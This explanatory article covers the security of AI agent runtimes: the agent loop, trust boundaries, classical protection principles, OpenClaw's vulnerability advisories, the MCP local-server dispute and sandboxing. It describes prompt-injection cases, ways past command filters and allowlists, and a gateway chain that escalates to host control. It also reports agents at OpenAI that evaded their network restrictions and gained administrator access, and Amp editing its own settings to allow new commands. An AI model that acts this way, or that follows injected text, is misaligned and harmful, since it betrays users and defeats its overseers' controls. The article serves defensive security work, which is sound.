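# Security of AI agent runtimes: sandboxing, permissions and trust between components

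## What an agent runtime does and what it must protect

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. The model only turns text into more text. A second program, the agent runtime, assembles the model's input, reads its output, runs the tools that the output requests and stores the results. These tools range from reading a file to running a shell command or sending a message. Many developers call the runtime a "harness". *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) defines a harness as the layer around the model's reasoning loop that coordinates tool execution, context, safety enforcement and saved sessions.

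Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are runtimes for writing software. OpenClaw, an open-source project that appeared in November 2025, is a general assistant that works across a user's files, shell, email, calendar and chat accounts. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) proposes four conditions for belonging to this class: a loop, tools, context management, and some control over what the agent does. Claude Code and Codex meet these conditions, but an editor feature that suggests the next lines of code does not, because it keeps no state about a task.

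An agent's runtime needs authority to be useful. OpenClaw, for example, needs keys for the model service, credentials for the user's accounts and access to local files. The security problem is to stop anyone else from using that authority, and to prevent unintended damage, while the runtime processes text from strangers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, three universities and elsewhere, argues that this problem has to be solved outside the model, in the surrounding system.

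### One request, step by step

Suppose a bookkeeper asks her agent, in a chat window, to enter the amount from this morning's invoice in the expenses spreadsheet. A supplier emailed the invoice, which is for $1,240. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent loop as a short algorithm that fits this case well.

The runtime waits for an event, such as a chat message, a call from another web service or a timer. Messages come in through the gateway, the component that connects the runtime to outside channels and controls who may talk to the agent, for example with a list of approved accounts. The bookkeeper's account is on the list, so her message passes. The gateway doesn't check the supplier, because the supplier's email enters later by another route.

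Next the runtime gathers context. It retrieves the history of the session, C, and whatever stored memory seems relevant, M, perhaps a note on where the expenses file is. The prompt builder combines these with the agent's identity I (its name, manner and standing instructions), the descriptions of its tools T and the descriptions of its skills S:

system prompt = f(I, M, T, S, C)

The bookkeeper's message becomes the user prompt. The two prompts are the first entries in a message list, and the loop then runs as follows:

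1. The runtime sends the whole list to the model and appends the model's output to the list.
2. If the output is a tool call, the runtime parses it, runs the tool and appends the result.
3. The runtime returns to step 1, unless the model has signalled that it is done or the loop has reached its maximum number of steps.

Handling the invoice takes three rounds. In the first, the model's output is a request to search the mail, and the runtime appends the text of the supplier's email to the list. In the second, the output is a request to write 1,240 to a spreadsheet cell. In the third, the output is a sentence confirming the entry, which the gateway delivers to the bookkeeper.

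From the second round on, the supplier's words sit in the same list as the system prompt and the bookkeeper's request, and the model receives the whole list each round. The supplier's words may also outlast the task. When a list grows long, runtimes replace it with a summary, a step called compaction. Claude Code does this when fewer than about 13,000 tokens (word fragments) of space remain, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents. Pirch and colleagues warn that compaction can carry a tool's error, or text that an attacker planted, into memory and so into later sessions.

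The loop is similar across products. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a six-phase loop shared by Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, in which the last phase checks whether the context has exceeded its limit. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* page lists intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence.

### The components and what they can reach

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited the source code of this software and named its parts in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*. The table lists those parts, adds the gateway, and describes what each does in the invoice task.

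| Component | Part in the invoice task | What its job requires it to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Accepts the request, delivers the reply | Chat accounts and their login tokens |
| Prompt builder | Joins instructions, memory, history and request | Instruction files, memory files, session history |
| Parser and tool dispatcher | Turn model output into a mail search and a spreadsheet write | Shell, files, browser, applications |
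| Skill loader | Loads a bookkeeping skill, if the user has installed one | Third-party packages, sometimes with code |
| Memory writer | Notes where the expenses file is | Files that shape later sessions |
| Network client | Contacts the mail server and the model service | Outside addresses, keys, logs |
| Permission check | Allows or refuses each tool call | The policy and the user's approvals |

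A skill is an installable package that describes how to reach a goal. The model chooses the tool calls when the agent runs, so the same skill can lead to different actions in different contexts, though users sometimes mistake it for a fixed procedure. Some skills also include their own programs.

The right-hand column shows what each job requires. In a local agent such as OpenClaw or Nanobot (a deliberately small runtime in the same style), nothing limits a component to what its own row lists. Zhang and colleagues observe that every stage runs on the host with the privileges of the user who launched the agent. A fault in the code that parses model output therefore exposes the shell, the browser and the saved passwords.

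Nor is it enough for each part to work correctly by itself. A harmless skill gives no protection if the loader runs setup code before the permission check, and a sandbox gives none if the dispatcher finds its tool outside the sandbox. The audit accordingly places its five trust boundaries where data meets a privileged operation, each with a yes-or-no question. For the invoice task they come to roughly these:

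- Is this caller allowed to start a task?
- Is the email's text safe to place among trusted instructions?
- Is the value in the spreadsheet call safe to hand to the program that executes it?
- Does the write stay inside the permitted folder?
- Is an outgoing address, log line or error message safe to release?

Ordinary code can do much of the checking of callers, folders and addresses. Answering the question about the email's text is much harder because it requires judging what natural language means.

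### The comparison with an operating system

Operating systems have long faced a related problem, because they run programs for people who make mistakes, on machines that other people share. The core of the system, the kernel, controls the disks and network hardware. Other programs can reach these only through a fixed set of requests to the kernel, called system calls. Pirch and colleagues map agents onto this scheme. The language model corresponds to an untrusted user, the runtime to the kernel, tools to system calls, and skills to programs. The model's context is like working memory, stored files are like a disk, and the timers that wake the agent are like a scheduler.

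The mapping implies that a runtime should keep enforcing its policy after someone has manipulated the model, just as a kernel keeps protecting the machine after a user falls for a phishing email. The agents in the study keep security guidance in text files that go into the prompt. Such written warnings cannot provide this protection, because only the model applies them and later text in the context can override them.

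Current runtimes don't fit this comparison, though. Hardware stops an ordinary program from overwriting the kernel, but in all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that controls file access runs at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. One of the four, Nvidia's NemoClaw, runs all of OpenClaw inside a sandbox, which protects the host but does little to separate the agent's tools and sessions from one another.

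Coding agents differ in whether the operating system enforces their restrictions. *Harness Engineering* lists four permission layers in Codex, the last of them a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Claude Code offers such a sandbox as an option. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), which compares the architecture of five open coding agents, reports that one is protected only by permission checks inside its own logic.

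The shared context is a second point of failure, because an agent's tools all put their results there and each result can influence every later call. Two programs in one shell script, by contrast, cannot read each other's memory and exchange data only through pipes or files. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate isolation between tool calls in any of the four agents. A language model also receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens. It has no equivalent of the feature in modern processors that can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so that incoming data cannot run as code. Developers have tried marking off the data with delimiters and training models to respect them, but persistent attackers have kept getting past these defenses.

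Agents also lack a single point where most reads can be checked. On Unix-like systems, almost every read of stored data goes through one system call, so one check covers nearly all of them. An agent may have a file-reading tool, a shell with many commands that read files, and a skill that includes its own file-reading code. A malicious skill may even replace a trusted tool, and the runtime then runs the replacement under the trusted tool's name.

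The last gap is what *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the "semantic gap" between plain-language requests and the low-level actions that a system can check. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs at installation, but an agent's purpose changes with every request. A kernel can restrict a process to the expenses file, for example, but it cannot check whether 1,240 is the right number.

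The analogy is therefore more useful for identifying which protections an agent runtime should have than for describing existing runtimes. Many of these protections require ordinary engineering that developers have not yet done, but nobody has a dependable method for separating instructions from data inside the model.

### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker can do and which parts of the system can be relied on. Here the attacker controls some of what the agent reads. In the invoice task, anyone who can email the bookkeeper can do this. Attackers can also use webpages, documents, code repositories and tool outputs. They need no access to the model's internals and no earlier break-in. Pirch and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the runtime's source code and default settings, which is standard in operating-system security and plainly right for open-source agents.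 They exclude physical access to the machine, attacks on the web page for managing the agent, and interference with the first pairing of user and agent, so anyone deploying an agent has to cover those separately.

The best-known attack under this model is prompt injection, in which the agent reads material containing text that the model follows as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison named it in September 2022. His *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) discusses a demonstration by Riley Goodside, who put an instruction inside a passage to be translated and got the model to follow it instead of translating. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs part of a user's input as a command. Databases have a reliable remedy, the prepared statement, which fixes the command before the data arrives.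 In the invoice task, an injection would be a passage in the email that asks the agent to do something the bookkeeper never wanted.

An attacker can also influence a tool call without injecting instructions. If a supplier's email gives a false amount and the model copies it into the call, an outsider has chosen that value even though the model followed no instruction from the email. Perfectly separating instructions from data would not prevent this.

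The other half of the threat model concerns the model itself, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats as an untrusted component. The paper makes no assumption about why the model might propose a bad action. The cause may be an injection, an error or a wrong objective learned in training. As an example of the last, the paper describes an incident at OpenAI in which agents acted without direction from an outside attacker. The agents were under internal training and evaluation, with some safeguards switched off, and got around their network restrictions through a shared service. They compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

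Whether a violation occurs therefore depends on what happens at the action boundary, meaning the interfaces through which the agent reads files, runs commands, sends traffic or changes stored state. If the model requests something forbidden and the runtime refuses, no violation has occurred. This is a conservative assumption, and the paper acknowledges that more robust models can substantially reduce successful attacks. It objects only to relying on them alone, because a security argument should still hold when the model changes.

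### The classical principles

Most of the vocabulary for guarding such a boundary comes from the 1970s. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* offered eight design principles because no one knew how to build a system without flaws. It described the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* restates several of them for agents and adds ideas from related work.

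The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of parts that must work correctly for the whole system to be secure. John Rushby introduced the term in 1981. For an agent, the TCB includes the host's operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the component that enforces it. The model is outside the TCB, and so are most tools and everything they return. In the invoice task, the spreadsheet tool can stay outside the TCB as long as something inside the TCB limits which files the tool can open.

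The reference monitor enforces the policy by permitting or refusing each action. Anderson (1972) described it for the US Air Force in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The policy can be pictured as a matrix, with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. The bookkeeper's agent would have "read" under the mailbox, "write" under the expenses file and nothing elsewhere. Anderson required that nobody can tamper with the monitor, that every access invokes it, and that it is small enough to analyze and test completely. He then assessed a Honeywell operating system of the day against these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to verify. The permission layers of Claude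 Code and Codex both include a language model that judges proposed actions. Such a model may well catch attacks, but it cannot meet Anderson's third requirement because it is too large to analyze and test completely.

Anderson's second requirement is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation, in which the system checks every access to every object for authority. They extend it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and they are wary of programs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. An agent takes this risk when it reuses a user's approval for the rest of the session.

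Least privilege means that every program and user operates with the smallest set of permissions that will do the job. This limits the harm from an accident or an attack and leaves fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong. The invoice task requires only reading one mailbox and writing one file, so under least privilege the agent gets no shell and no permission to send email. A runtime can grant such narrow access through capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each carry the right to use one resource.

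Tamper resistance prevents users and programs from altering the mechanism that restricts them. Saltzer and Schroeder noticed that the mechanism separating users in a shared computer also had to guard its own tables, or a user could rewrite them. Similarly, an agent with write access to the file that holds its permission rules can rewrite those rules.

Secure information flow governs where data may go after a program has legitimately read it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "putting strings on information" and found the existing attempts rare and incomplete. One early system, ADEPT, gave each output file the highest classification among its inputs. The following year Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, put the idea in mathematical form. Denning's model has five parts: storage objects N, processes P, security classes SC, an operator ⊕ that combines classes, and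 a relation → that says which flows are allowed. If a program computes a value from inputs of classes A and B, it may store the value in an object of class D only if

A ⊕ B → D

This rule is hard to apply to a language model because the model mixes everything in its context. For now, the only safe assumption is that each output carries the labels of every input. Once the supplier's email is in the context, even the confirmation to the bookkeeper has to be treated as coming partly from the supplier.

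*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds a principle about the human weak link, related to the older advice to make protection easy to use. People approve prompts they do not understand, and administrators write policies that are too loose. The paper then sorts eleven real attacks on agents by the principles each one broke. All eleven broke secure information flow. The tally lists six as breaking least privilege, but the discussion also blames excess privilege for a seventh, an attack on ChatGPT's memory feature. Complete mediation failed in three cases, tamper resistance in two and the human safeguard in two. Every attack broke at least two principles. The researchers picked the cases as illustrations, so the counts do not show how common each failure is in the field.

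## Why some security flaws return after each patch

Developers usually respond to an attack by closing the path it used, but a neighboring path sometimes stays open. Claude Code, for example, asks the user whether to trust a project before it starts work there. In versions before 1.0.111, code from an untrusted project could run before the user answered. Anthropic patched this flaw and later, in version 2.0.65, patched a second one that let a malicious project send out data, including the user's API keys, before the user answered. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, notes that both flaws occur between opening a project and the trust decision taking effect.

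An implementation bug is a mismatch between the design and the code. Suppose the bookkeeper's runtime should confine spreadsheet writes to one folder, but an error in comparing file paths lets it write to a neighboring folder. The developer can fix the problem by correcting the comparison. With a design flaw, the code does what the designer intended, but the design relies on a false assumption that an attacker can exploit. If the gateway accepts any chat message whose sender has the bookkeeper's name, and the chat platform lets people choose their own names, a stranger can get in by using that name.

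One way to test a fix is to write down the assumption the attacker broke, then check whether the design no longer relies on it or the fix only blocks one way of breaking it. If the fix only blocks one way, more reports are likely. The result can depend on how broadly the assumption is stated, so a patch may pass the test for one component but fail it for the whole product.

In security engineering, "penetrate and patch" means breaking into a system, closing the hole and trying again. Doubts about this approach go back at least to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder reported that break-in exercises against many general-purpose systems had all succeeded, even where security had been an important design goal. A successful break-in reveals one hole but not how many others remain, and closing that hole doesn't change whatever produced them.

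### The OpenClaw advisories

OpenClaw has an unusually large public record of vulnerabilities. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) covers 470 security advisories (notices that describe a vulnerability) filed from January 31 to April 15, 2026. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by mid-February. Another 150 followed by the end of the month, while the developers were still merging the first patches, and the other 247 by mid-April. The researchers classified the advisories by the part of the runtime where the vulnerable operation happens and by the attacker's technique. For selected cases, they also compared the code before and after the fix.

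| Part of the runtime | February set | Full set | Share of full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel adapters (links to chat platforms) | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary (the sandbox's edge) | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Skills and plugins | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Everything else | 5 | 17 | 3.6% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

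The gateway also had the most serious findings, with 7 advisories rated critical and 47 rated high. The last row combines the model's context window (11), the host (3), the connection to the model provider (2) and communication between agents (1).

These numbers measure what people looked for and reported. OpenClaw collected more than 200,000 stars on GitHub within weeks of its relaunch in January, which led many researchers to examine it. A less popular runtime could have few advisories because nobody checked. One cause can also produce many advisories if it occurs in many components. The counts also don't show what proportion of the flaws are design flaws, because the study sorts advisories by place and technique, not by whether the design or the code was at fault.

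The evidence for recurring causes comes instead from close readings of individual patches. Several of these readings still use the February set of advisories, so the detailed discussion of channel adapters covers 35 advisories rather than 119, and the gateway discussion starts from 40 advisories.

### A command filter that judged text

Before OpenClaw runs a shell command on the host, a filter compares it with a list of approved programs. The filter splits the command's text into words, finds the program's name and checks the options. The shell then interprets the same text by its own rules, and so does the program that the shell starts. Between February 22 and 24, the developers patched three cases in which these readings differed:

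- Shells join two lines when the first ends in a certain way. The filter treated the join as an ordinary character and so missed a second command nested inside an approved one.
- Some program files contain many tools, including a shell, and select one by the first word after the program's name. When a user permanently approved a shell command run this way, the filter stored an approval for the whole file, which then covered any other command given to that shell.
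- Many command-line tools accept shortened option names. The filter banned a dangerous option of a sorting tool under its full name only, so the shortened name got through.

People reported these as three bugs, and the developers fixed each one separately. Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the assumption that a program can tell what a command will do by analyzing its text.

None of the patches removes this premise, but some achieve more than others. The fix for shortened options expands each name before checking it and rejects any option it can't identify. The old code allowed unlisted options, so this patch reverses the default and blocks options that nobody anticipated. The fix for multi-tool programs required a new module that recognizes two such programs by name, so a third would presumably need another patch.

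The study suggests that the filter could interpret each command as the shell would, or the runtime could start approved programs directly, with a fixed list of arguments and without the shell. Starting programs directly would eliminate the line-joining problem and any other difference between how the filter and the shell interpret a command. It wouldn't fix the other two cases, because a program interprets its own arguments however it was started. Limiting what the running process can reach, whatever its command looked like, would cover all three. Tests of real denylists, described in the section on permission rules, give further reason not to depend on command text alone.

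### Thirteen advisories about names

OpenClaw connects to 15 chat platforms, each through its own adapter. Each adapter checks whether a message's sender is on the operator's list of approved people. Platforms generally give an account a permanent identifier and a name that its owner can change. In the February set, 13 advisories concerned adapters that accepted the changeable name.

On Nextcloud Talk, for instance, the check passed if either the permanent identifier or the display name was on the list. Any user could therefore give the agent instructions by changing their display name to that of an approved person. Telegram usernames carried another risk. If an approved contact gave one up, whoever claimed it next gained access to the agent.

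OpenClaw's own tests show that this flaw was a design decision. One Telegram test confirmed that the adapter let in group messages from people listed by username. When the developers fixed the flaw, they kept the test, renamed it and reversed the expected result.

In both fixes, the developers mostly deleted code. They removed the comparison of names and kept the comparison of permanent identifiers. In the Nextcloud adapter, they also removed "name" from the list of match types, so the compiler now reports an error if any other code still depends on it. The patches removed the mistaken assumption that a name proves identity, but only from these two adapters.

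The result is less good for the project as a whole, because another assumption remained, that each adapter's author would independently choose the right field. The same set included ten advisories about a different check, which verifies that an incoming web request comes from the platform. Here too, each author had decided separately, and adapters omitted the check or made exceptions to it. The adapter for Twilio, a telephone and messaging service, had an exception that its own documentation called "less secure".

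Simple arithmetic shows the cost of this arrangement. Fifteen adapters with two checks each give

15 × 2 = 30

places where somebody has to get a security decision right. A shared module that performs both checks for every adapter gives 2. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each place independently has a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is then

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79% with separate checks, and 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10% with shared ones.

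A sixteenth adapter would add two more places under the first arrangement and none under the second. Real errors aren't independent, since adapter authors tend to find the same shortcut convenient, and a mistake in the shared module would affect all 15 platforms at once. Each adapter would still have to specify to the module which of its platform's fields is permanent. Suwansathit and colleagues would therefore require every new adapter to use a shared security interface that makes its author identify that field. They argue that a shared identity check, written and audited once, would have prevented all 13 advisories.

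### Three gateway faults that combined

The other pattern concerns faults that look modest one at a time. OpenClaw's gateway passes requests between the agent and the process that runs commands on the host. Clients log in to it with a secret token, and three decisions about this connection combined badly:

1. The code for outgoing messages let its caller choose the gateway's address. A caller could therefore make OpenClaw connect to a machine of the caller's choice.
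2. The agent's tools accepted such an address too. The client sends its token while connecting, so an attacker who influenced one tool call could receive the token.
3. Anyone holding the token could use the ordinary command channel to change the list of approved commands. The attacker could approve a command of their own, and the host would then run it.

Together, these flaws let an attacker go from a single tool call to control of the host. The study describes them as three advisories of moderate or high severity, but its references list only two, one of which covers both address faults. Either way, anyone who ranked the advisories by their individual scores would have underestimated the danger.

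Each decision made sense if everyone was cooperative. Permission to decide which commands need approval is much greater than permission to run commands, because it includes the power to cancel the policy. Still, it seems natural to assume that an operator with the lesser permission also has the greater one. The developers removed that assumption with another small deletion, which took the approval-changing operations out of the command channel. They also made the message code ignore addresses from its callers, and made the tools accept only local addresses and the one the operator has configured.

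These fixes break this particular chain, but they don't add a component that tracks a request's whole route, from the model's output through the gateway to the host. The study recommends that each request carry a record of who started it, and that one shared check decide whether that party may perform the requested operation with the given arguments. Without such a check, developers have to notice for themselves when two decisions that are reasonable locally are unsafe together.

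### The same causes in other products

OpenClaw grew quickly and had no mature process for handling vulnerability reports, so its problems might not be typical of other products. The eleven attacks in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* involve products from several companies, so they are broader evidence. All eleven broke secure information flow. The table below lists the other principles that the paper's summary table marks as broken. The last column below shows where the paper's written discussion differs.

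| Product | What happened after the agent read the attacker's text | Other principles broken | Written discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | It hid private data in a link for the user to click | Least privilege, complete mediation | Same |
| Devin, first attack | It opened its file system to the internet | Least privilege | Same |
| Devin, second attack | It sent out stored secrets | Least privilege | Same |
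| ChatGPT memory | It saved instructions that leaked later conversations | Tamper resistance | Adds least privilege |
| Amp | It edited its own settings to allow new commands | Tamper resistance | Same |
| DeepSeek | Its output ran as a script in the user's browser | Complete mediation | Same |
| Command-line tools | Their output contained codes that controlled the terminal | Complete mediation | Same |
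| ChatGPT Operator | It copied personal data to the attacker's page | Human weak link | Omits human weak link |
| Cursor | It leaked secrets from the user's files | Least privilege | Adds complete mediation and tamper resistance |
| Claude Code | It leaked keys through a network diagnostic command | Least privilege | Same |
| Computer-use agents | They pasted a webpage's command into a terminal | Least privilege, human weak link | Same |

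Going by the discussion, complete mediation failed in four cases, not three, and tamper resistance in three, not two. The human safeguard failed in one, not two, which leaves the Operator attack with a single broken principle. These differences don't undermine the argument, but they show how much the classification depends on judgment. A category that includes all eleven attacks also does little to distinguish them. The sample is narrow, since ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of one researcher, Johann Rehberger, whose site is among the paper's listed affiliations.

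Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, could edit the file that determined which commands it could run without asking. This resembles the third gateway fault in OpenClaw, where someone subject to the policy could rewrite it. The DeepSeek and command-line attacks resemble the failure of OpenClaw's command filter. In both, one component treated text as harmless and the next, a browser or a terminal, executed it.

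The Claude Code attack shows how a patch can miss the cause of a flaw. Anthropic required the user's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but exempted a diagnostic command that checks whether another machine responds. The command first looks up the machine's address, and that lookup can carry data out. Taking the command off the exempt list closes this leak, but the list would still depend on the assumption that no other command on it can send data. Only a control on network traffic makes that assumption unnecessary.

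Rashidi looks for common causes in a different place, the research literature. After reviewing 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 on the security of agents' execution environments, Rashidi proposes four root causes:

- Nothing in the model's input separates untrusted content from instructions.
- The system checks a permission once and then trusts it indefinitely, even if the thing it checked has changed.
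- A mechanism determines whether an action is permitted in general, but not whether the user wants it done now.
- Researchers test defenses against attacks that they invented themselves, instead of failures observed in real use.

The released Telegram username is a clear example of the second cause, because the operator approved a name that later belonged to someone else. For the third cause, Rashidi cites a 500-scenario benchmark on unrequested actions. Leaving out the sentence that stated what the agent was authorized to do raised the rate of such actions in Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%. The agent's permissions allowed all of those actions, so no permission check would have stopped them.

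Unlike the other three, the fourth cause doesn't make a runtime vulnerable, though it may explain why people trust a defense that later fails. OpenClaw's command filter, which failed at the simpler job of recognizing a forbidden command, also doesn't fit neatly under any of the four causes. Rashidi presents the scheme as an interpretation, and it seems most useful as a checklist. None of the 17 types of work in the review addresses more than two of the causes. Sandboxing addresses none of them directly, but it limits the damage from all four and from causes that nobody has identified yet.

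### The dispute over how MCP starts local servers

People can also disagree about whether a design is flawed at all. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that Anthropic created in late 2024 for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. Some servers run on the user's own machine, and the agent's runtime must start them by running a command from a configuration. The runtime then exchanges messages with the new process through its standard input and output (stdio). Anthropic has since given the protocol to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation but still maintains the reference libraries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*.

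In April 2026, the security company OX Security objected to this arrangement in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*. The libraries run any command they receive. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, they return an error, but only after it has run. OX calls this an architectural decision, not a coding error, and argues that every developer who builds on the libraries inherits the risk.

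OX estimates the exposure at more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. These figures don't show how many systems a stranger could attack, because one machine can account for many downloads and an attacker needs some way to influence the command. OX's demonstrations are stronger evidence, since its researchers ran commands on six live platforms and got a malicious test package into nine of the eleven MCP registries they tried.

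OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes several ways an attacker could supply the command that launches an MCP server. Some web products let visitors or registered users enter the command in a settings form. Others offered only remote servers in the form but still accepted a local one if someone altered the request. In Windsurf, a code editor, a malicious webpage could cause the agent to change the MCP configuration, and the new command ran without further action by the user. The other editors OX tested asked for at least one approval first.

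Two products, Flowise and Upsonic, already guarded against the problem with allowlists of permitted programs. OX bypassed both lists by using an option of a permitted program to run something else. OpenClaw's command filter has the same weakness, although different developers wrote it. The advisory also lists five vulnerabilities that other researchers had reported separately in 2025 and 2026 and that OX attributes to the same cause.

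OX wanted the change made once, in the libraries. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post on the findings, lists its four proposals:

1. Run only commands declared in a manifest, a file that describes the server in advance.
2. Restrict launch commands to an allowlist.
3. Make developers switch on a "dangerous mode" explicitly before the library will run arbitrary commands.
4. Have marketplaces verify the servers they distribute.

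Anthropic declined to change the protocol. According to OX, Anthropic replied that the behavior was intended, that the stdio design was a secure default, and that developers were responsible for sanitizing input (removing or rejecting anything dangerous in it). However, VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that the only word on record from Anthropic itself is "expected". Anthropic did revise its security policy to advise care with stdio connections, as Assured (2026) reported in May.

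Anthropic's side has a good technical argument. Starting a local server means running a program, so a library that couldn't run programs couldn't start one. VentureBeat notes that sanitizing the command might also only move the problem. An attacker who can choose which server to start can supply an innocent-looking command and put the harmful code in the server. The practice isn't unique to MCP, either. ARMO, another security company, points out that code editors, package installers and version-control tools have run commands from project files for years.

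Several other vendors also rejected OX's reports. Some replied that their products exist to let users run code. Others said that they supply only the connection and that developers must secure what they build on it. Still others relied on a sandbox. OX concedes that a sandbox can keep an attacker away from other users' data, but says the attacker could still use the vendor's computers to mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic.

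The design rests on the assumption that whoever writes the launch configuration is entitled to run programs on that machine. This is true for a desktop application if only its owner edits the file, so nothing needs fixing there. It is false when a web product offers the configuration form to strangers, or when an agent that reads webpages can edit the file. The flaw is therefore in how these products use the libraries. But the libraries came with no warning for developers, and dozens of disclosures suggest that leaving each project to discover the danger alone works badly, much as it did for OpenClaw's adapters.

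By the same test, some of OX's proposals are more useful than others. An allowlist of programs would have the gap that OX found in Flowise, unless it also specified their exact arguments. A manifest helps only if the attacker can't write it. The "dangerous mode" switch wouldn't stop any attack by itself, but it would make developers state an assumption that many had evidently never considered, and it would require little change to existing designs. Checks by marketplaces would address malicious packages but not the exposed forms.

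Product developers can fix the problem more completely. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* suggests that they define the permitted commands in advance and let users choose among them. Users can then select a server but can't write their own commands, so the product has no user-written commands to sanitize. Denying the agent write access to the configuration would similarly be a more complete fix for the Windsurf attack.

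The protocol has changed since, but apparently not in how clients start local servers. The revision of July 28, 2026 removed sessions and the opening handshake between client and server, according to the change list of the Model Context Protocol (2026). The summary on the Model Context Protocol blog highlights stricter authorization, request routing and a framework for extensions, and mentions no change to how local servers are started. Removing the handshake doesn't resolve the dispute, because a local program has to be running before it can answer any message.

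An earlier proposal, Model Context Protocol's *MCP client security requirements for local server*, would require client software to show the complete command and get the user's consent before installing a local server. This would help someone who clicks on a malicious installation link, if they can understand the command. It would help the operator of a web service less, because the person giving consent may be the attacker.

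### Patching while the design changes

Redesign causes disruption that a patch avoids. When OpenClaw stopped accepting Telegram usernames, the change would have locked out everyone whom operators had listed by username. The developers therefore wrote a repair tool that looks up each username's numeric identifier through Telegram and rewrites the list. The tool can find only the account that currently has the username, so operators should still confirm that the account belongs to the right person. A change to a shared protocol affects far more people. The Agentic AI Foundation published a guide to July's MCP revision for everyone who had built or used a server, covering each major change and what they needed to do about it.

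Security fixes can also add a lot of code, and every added line could contain a bug. The fix for OpenClaw's container settings, which the section on the sandbox's edge examines, added 691 lines. The deletions described above carried much less risk of introducing bugs.

While a decision about the protocol is pending, attackers can still exploit the known flaw in unpatched products, and they don't need another. LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to language models, received a patch for its MCP flaw, and its users were right to install it without waiting. For products without a patch, OX Security recommends keeping the service off the public internet, disabling the feature that accepts launch commands, and running the rest in a sandbox.

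## Sandboxes: confining what the agent's code can reach

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, whatever the program tries to do. Suppose the supplier's invoice arrives as a PDF, and the bookkeeper's agent writes a short script to extract the amount. The script only needs to read that file and return one number. If it tries to open the bookkeeper's saved passwords, a sandbox that excludes them blocks the attempt, regardless of why the script made it.

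Sandboxing helps when an attack looks like an ordinary request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prepared prompt. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's model-level defenses rely on what the user appears to want, and here the user had entered the instruction. Limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped the theft because they don't depend on anyone recognizing the attack.

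### Five kinds of isolation

Sandboxes differ in where they intercept a program's system calls and in how much of the host's own code the program can still reach.

The lightest kind of sandbox runs the program directly on the host, under rules that the host's kernel enforces. On Linux, a namespace gives a process its own view of a resource, such as the file tree or the network. A seccomp filter makes the kernel refuse certain system calls. With Landlock, a process gives up access to every path except those on a list, and can't get it back. Claude Code and Codex use Bubblewrap on Linux to set up namespaces. On macOS they use Seatbelt, which makes the kernel check each operation against a profile.

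If the invoice script tries to read the password file, a file namespace can make that path appear not to exist, while Landlock and Seatbelt return an error. Claude Code uses a proxy for network requests, a program outside the sandbox that checks the name of the requested host. On Linux, the script runs in a network namespace from which it can reach only the proxy. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks all other connections by default. Programs that ignore the proxy settings, including most database drivers, fail to connect, according to Anthropic.

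The order in which a sandbox applies its rules also matters. NVIDIA's OpenShell, an open-source runtime for confining agents, enters the network namespace, gives up administrator rights, applies Landlock and then installs its final seccomp filter. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the namespace comes first because setting it up takes administrator rights, and Landlock comes after OpenShell gives up those rights because giving them up requires reading system files that Landlock restricts. The final filter blocks calls that could rearrange the file system or inspect another process's memory.

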